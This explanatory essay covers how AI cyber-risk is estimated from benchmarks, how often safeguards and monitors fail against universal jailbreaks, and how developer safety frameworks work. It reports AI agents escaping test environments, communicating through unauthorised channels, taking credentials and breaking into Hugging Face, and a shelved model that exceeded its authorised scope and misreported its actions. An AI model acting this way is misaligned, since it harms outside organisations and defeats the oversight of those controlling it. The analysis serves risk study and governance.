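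Probation also works on people because they have something to lose. A clerk who steals may lose her job and her reputation, and may even go to jail. Nobody has good grounds to assume that the threat of being withdrawn restrains a model in the same way, and a model that did want to stay in use would have a reason to hide its faults. Withdrawing a model prevents further harm but does not undo the harm it has already done. OpenAI quickly took down the results its model had posted on GitHub, but other participants had already seen the method, and at least six later record entries cited it.

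Sanctions are more likely to affect the developer, which has customers and a reputation to protect. A buyer can use the contract to make the developer liable for losses and to require notice of every new version. The buyer's staff can limit what each copy may do and keep complete records of its actions, which few employees would accept. After an incident, they can put the model in much the same situation many times to see how often it repeats the behavior.

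## From test scores to estimates of risk

A buyer who limits what each copy of a model may do still has to decide how much harm to expect from it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 96.7% of a set of hacking challenges. That score measures ability, not risk, which combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be.

Suppose a model can help criminals write ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Whether this causes harm depends partly on the model's propensity, since it may refuse to help, or may break into a computer without being asked. Criminals also need to get access to the model and past the developer's safeguards. The total damage grows with exposure, meaning how many people use the model and how many companies have weak defences. It also depends on severity, because losing patient records harms a hospital more than losing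 an order book harms a bakery. A mediocre model that thousands of criminals can use freely may therefore pose more risk than a highly capable one that is never released.

### One attack in seven steps

Risk managers in most industries follow roughly the same steps. The table applies them to a gang that uses an AI model to attack small companies.

| Step | In the ransomware case | What tests contribute | What people have to judge |
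|---|---|---|---|
| Identify hazards | A gang uses the model against small companies | Whether the model can find and exploit software flaws | Who would want to do this, and to whom |
| Model the scenario | Break in, take control, steal files, lock them | Which stages the model can help with | Which stages the gang can't do without |
| Estimate likelihood and harm | Attacks a year, chance of success, loss per attack | The hardest tasks the model can do | How much that ability changes each number |
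| Set thresholds | The largest acceptable yearly loss | Nothing | How much harm the model's benefits justify |
| Treat the risk | Refusals, monitoring, access for vetted users only | How many test attacks the safeguards stop | Whether real attackers will find other ways in |
| Monitor | Watch accounts and reported attacks | Whether a new version is more capable | Which incidents are early warnings |
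| Review | Revise the estimate | Whether the old tests have become too easy | Whether the scenario itself is out of date |

### From solved puzzles to expected losses

The third step is to convert a benchmark score into a probability or a sum of money. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried this for one stage of an attack, the creation of malware. They used Cybench, a benchmark of 40 puzzles in which the solver breaks into a program to find a hidden piece of text. Experts looked at five of the puzzles, which had taken the fastest human teams between 7 minutes and 5.5 hours. For each puzzle, the experts estimated a gang's chance of success if that puzzle were the hardest its AI model could solve.

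The experts started from a 25% chance without AI. They raised it to 30 to 35% with the models of the time and to 40 to 65% with a model that could solve the hardest puzzles. Only seven experts answered every question, and the researchers excluded two of the seven for misreading what was asked.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, extended the method to nine complete attacks. In one, a gang breaks into a small company through software exposed to the internet, then demands money both to unlock the files and to keep them secret. For each attack, they estimate

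expected yearly loss = gangs × attempts per gang × chance of success × loss per successful attack

Suppose 100 gangs each make 20 attempts a year, each attempt has a 5% chance of success, and each success causes a loss of $200,000. The expected loss is $20 million a year. If AI raises each of these four factors by 20%, the expected loss roughly doubles, to $41 million.

The researchers assume that an attack succeeds only if every stage works, so they multiply the chances of success at each stage. If the gang has a 30% chance of breaking in, then a 60% chance of taking control, a 70% chance of stealing the files and finally a 40% chance of locking them, the whole attack has a 5% chance of success. If a model raises the chance of breaking in from 30% to 45% and changes nothing else, the expected loss rises by half.

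Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the factors for the small-company attack at different levels of AI ability, as measured by Cybench and by BountyBench, a benchmark of real software flaws. They gave a best guess and a plausible range, discussed their reasons, and revised their answers. A computer then repeatedly picked an expert, drew a value for each factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplied the values. The resulting spread of possible losses reflects how unsure the experts were.

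This scenario alone required 50 estimates from each expert. For the other eight, Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts, and one human expert checked the answers. The estimates suggested that the AI models of late 2025 increased the risk in seven of the nine scenarios, and that a model able to solve the hardest selected tasks would increase it considerably more.

These results depend heavily on who did the estimating. Both Claude and human experts assessed the small-company attack. Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of gangs were up to 70% lower. When the estimates were multiplied together, the experts' estimated increase in total risk could be more than ten times Claude's. Nobody knows whose estimates were closer to the truth, because there is no record of actual losses to compare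 them with.

In two scenarios, espionage by a leading state and ransomware against large companies, the expected loss was lower when attackers used the AI models of the time. Claude's explanation was that unreliable tools would hinder skilled attackers. But part of the drop occurred because Claude often replaced the original estimates with narrower ranges. The original estimates allowed for a small chance of enormous losses, which raises the average.

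The scores sometimes contributed very little to the estimates. Amateur phishing, in which criminals trick people with fake messages, showed the largest increase in estimated risk from the AI of the time. Claude justified this by saying that models can already write personalised emails, which neither benchmark tests. Messick would have said that the benchmarks left out part of the construct, and Claude filled the gap with general knowledge.

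Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, but the method is still useful for finding where people disagree. Two experts who both call a model "high risk" may have different reasons. Separate estimates of each factor would show whether they disagree about the number of gangs or the chance of a break-in, and the researchers could then look for evidence on that factor.

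### How much safeguards help

These estimates assume that attackers can use all of the model's capabilities, so they describe the risk before any safeguards. To find the remaining risk, an evaluator needs to know how often the safeguards fail against people who are trying to defeat them.

OpenAI reports that its monitoring system for GPT-5.6 caught 80.6% of the dangerous hacking cases in a deliberately difficult test set. If an attack needed ten separate pieces of forbidden help, and the monitor missed each one independently with a probability of 19.4%, the whole attack would get through about once in 13 million tries. OpenAI uses similar reasoning when it argues that serious hacking takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges, so an attacker who had to get past the safeguards again each time would soon give up.

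The ten pieces of help are no longer independent if an attacker finds a universal jailbreak, a trick that works on many different requests, because the same trick gets all ten. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of its tests of GPT-5.6, often within hours. Its testers could see the monitor's reasoning and exact rules, which real attackers cannot. OpenAI worked to block each trick they reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. For the ransomware estimate, the chance that someone finds and shares such a trick therefore matters more than the 80.6%.

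Someone also has to update the estimate as criminals change their methods. Murray and colleagues give the example of the Cl0p gang, which used to steal and lock files but increasingly only steals them. If other gangs do the same, a model's skill at locking files will matter less, even though its test score stays the same.

### Harm too rare to appear in a test

Ransomware attacks are common enough for investigators to count. Nobody has comparable counts of models sabotaging their owners' systems or launching attacks unprompted, and tests may well produce no cases either.

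A clean test still puts a limit on the failure rate. If a model fails with probability p on each trial, its chance of getting through 1,000 independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.003

After 1,000 trials without a failure, like 1,000 such sessions on probation, the true failure rate could be zero, but the 95% upper confidence bound is still about 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million uses. This bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of failure-free trials, so an evaluator needs about three million of them to lower it to one in a million. A single failure in 1,000 trials would raise the bound to about 0.47%.

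The trials have to be independent, which they rarely are. If an evaluator runs 20 situations 50 times each and the model always does the same thing in the same situation, the 1,000 trials give only as much information as 20, and the upper bound is 14%.

More seriously, the bound applies only to the conditions tested. Suppose 2% of real uses involve something the test left out, such as a model working overnight with access to passwords, and the model fails in a quarter of them. That comes to 5,000 failures in a million uses, well above the supposed maximum of 3,000. More trials under the same test conditions would make the evaluator more confident in a bound that is too low.

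OpenAI tries to test its models under typical conditions by replaying past ChatGPT conversations. The new model rewrites the last reply in each conversation, and another program labels the results. From such replays, OpenAI forecast that about 8.6 in every 100,000 of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies would break its rules on harassment. To check the method, it had GPT-5.5 redo replies from its own past conversations and compared the results with the originals. For misaligned behaviour, such as misreporting finished work, the median error was a factor of 1.5. With that error, a forecast of 20 cases per 100,000 could mean anything from 13 to 30.

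That is impressive for such low rates, but it checks only the replay. OpenAI also published forecasts for GPT-5.5 before its release, but could not fairly compare them with what happened afterwards because it had since changed its method. Replays also start from situations that people put an older model in, and people may give a more capable model jobs, tools and permissions that its predecessor never had.

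### Making firms manage their own risks

If nobody can measure a one-in-a-million failure rate before release, a law that forbids developers to exceed it will be hard to enforce. A law could instead prescribe particular safeguards, but they might be obsolete within a year. Cary Coglianese and David Lazer describe a third approach in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), in which the regulator requires each firm to study its own hazards, write a plan for controlling them and record how it carries out the plan. An American meat processor, for example, has to identify the points where bacteria could survive, set a limit for each, such as a minimum cooking temperature, and record whether it keeps to that limit.

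Coglianese and Lazer think management-based regulation suits industries where firms differ a lot and outcomes are hard to measure. Both conditions hold in AI, where developers also know far more about their models than any regulator does. The developers' own safety frameworks have much the same parts as this kind of regulation, but the developers wrote the requirements themselves and largely decide whether they have met them.

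OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels of dangerous capability. OpenAI may not release a model at the High level until its safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risk of severe harm. A model at the Critical level also needs such safeguards during development. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI's own leaders, recommends which safeguards to require.

For hacking, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. OpenAI decided GPT-5.6 Sol was below this level because the model found promising flaws in well-protected software but never turned one into a complete working attack.

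OpenAI could not at first rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level, and it confirmed the designation on 1 September 2026 in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit known flaws in a browser component. OpenAI worried that these flaws had appeared in Astra's training data, so it tested the model on 20 more recent ones. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and exploited two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it took over a computer through a well-protected browser and, separately, gained full control of an operating system from an ordinary user's account. These demonstrations match the definition of Critical much more closely than the perfect score does.

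Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons also depend on expert judgement. In May 2025 it applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model had crossed the relevant threshold. In a small trial, people using the model had scored about 2.5 times as high on plans for acquiring biological weapons as people with only the internet, and Anthropic could no longer rule out the danger. In the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026), Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that it had not crossed the later CB-2 threshold, which concerns novel weapons.

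These are thresholds of capability, and Murray and colleagues object that a company that never estimates the risk cannot say how much its safeguards reduce it. The phrase "sufficiently minimized" does not specify an amount. A company could object that the available numbers are too poor to use, as the researchers partly concede, but a threshold for expected losses would still force it to state its assumptions.

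There is some evidence that management-based rules work. *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (Bennear, 2007) compared about 31,000 American factories, some of them in 14 states that required plans for reducing toxic chemicals. Factories subject to these rules cut their toxic releases more than the others, even though the rules did not specify how or by how much.

The usual objection is that a firm can produce the documents without controlling the hazard. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. It had a safety case, a document meant to show that its hazards had been identified and dealt with. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the contractor had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. The people who prepared and approved the safety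 case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, because it had flown for decades.

Feedback may partly explain the difference between the factories and the Nimrod. A factory that weighs its chemicals every year can see whether its plan is working. The Nimrod's managers had no comparable figure for the chance of an explosion, and developers have none for the chance of an AI catastrophe. Outsiders can still check whether a framework ever makes a company do something costly. OpenAI's framework seems to have done so when the company delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards.

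### What the July 2026 report missed

OpenAI published its report on GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026. Between 11 and 13 July, its agents attacked the model-sharing website Hugging Face.

OpenAI's report had described the kind of misconduct that later occurred. The company warned that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond users' intentions more often than GPT-5.5 did, sometimes by getting around security controls. In one case, the model searched hidden files for login credentials and copied them to another machine without permission. But OpenAI also wrote that "absolute rates remain low", and nothing in the report would have led a reader to expect a break-in at another company within days.

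OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were taking part in internal hacking tests. They communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited flaws in shared infrastructure, reached the internet and broke into other organisations' systems. METR's investigation found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack, so the failures were not independent.

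OpenAI had based its forecasts on ordinary ChatGPT conversations and its staff's coding work, but an internal research model running with reduced safeguards was mainly responsible for the attack. The attack therefore does not exactly show that the forecasts were wrong, because they covered different conditions. The model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI believes that the safeguards in its public products would have prevented the attack. If so, the model was more dangerous while OpenAI was testing how dangerous it was than it would have been in those products.

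OpenAI's framework had a similar gap. It requires safeguards during development only from the Critical level, and OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High. In September, OpenAI said that safeguards for models as capable as Astra must also cover harmful actions the models take on their own, both during development and after release.

After the incident, OpenAI built a test from the hardest hacking tasks that the agents had been working on, and placed tempting security systems nearby that the model could attack instead. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get into those systems in 56% of the tests. If one use in 10,000 resembles the test, a 56% failure rate in those uses adds fewer than 6 cases per 100,000 uses to the overall rate. An evaluator who looked only at the overall rate would have had little reason to worry about how the model behaves in situations like the test.

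Astra made no such attempts. That is a large improvement, but 100 runs without an attempt, for example, would still be consistent with a rate of up to 3%. OpenAI had also trained and tested Astra with the incident in mind, and the model may have recognised the bait.

Better statistics might not have prevented the attack, because OpenAI already had relevant evidence. The behaviour behind it had emerged in the company's research environment in May, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed, or failed to act on, several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Of the seven steps, monitoring and review failed. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only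 the events of 7 to 13 July, so the outside investigation could explain little about why they failed.

### The model that OpenAI did not release

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because of its internal test results. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model sometimes carried on without asking permission and used outside tools when this could be unsafe.

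The new version was also better at finishing difficult tasks, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. The two changes may be related, since a model that keeps going past obstacles may do the same when the obstacle is a rule. The new version would have scored higher than the old one on a benchmark that rewarded only finished tasks.

GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. To decide against the launch, OpenAI needed to know only whether the new version was worse than the last one, not how much harm it would do. Comparing two versions is easier than forecasting harm, because a flaw in a test often affects both in much the same way. Comparison alone is not enough, though, because a model can be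 safer than its predecessor and still be unsafe.

No one can know whether the decision prevented any harm, just as an employer can't know how a rejected applicant would have worked out. OpenAI could keep the model in closely supervised use and check whether the two evaluations predict its behavior there. The results would also matter for later models, because OpenAI plans to build future versions of GPT-6 on the same base model, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*.
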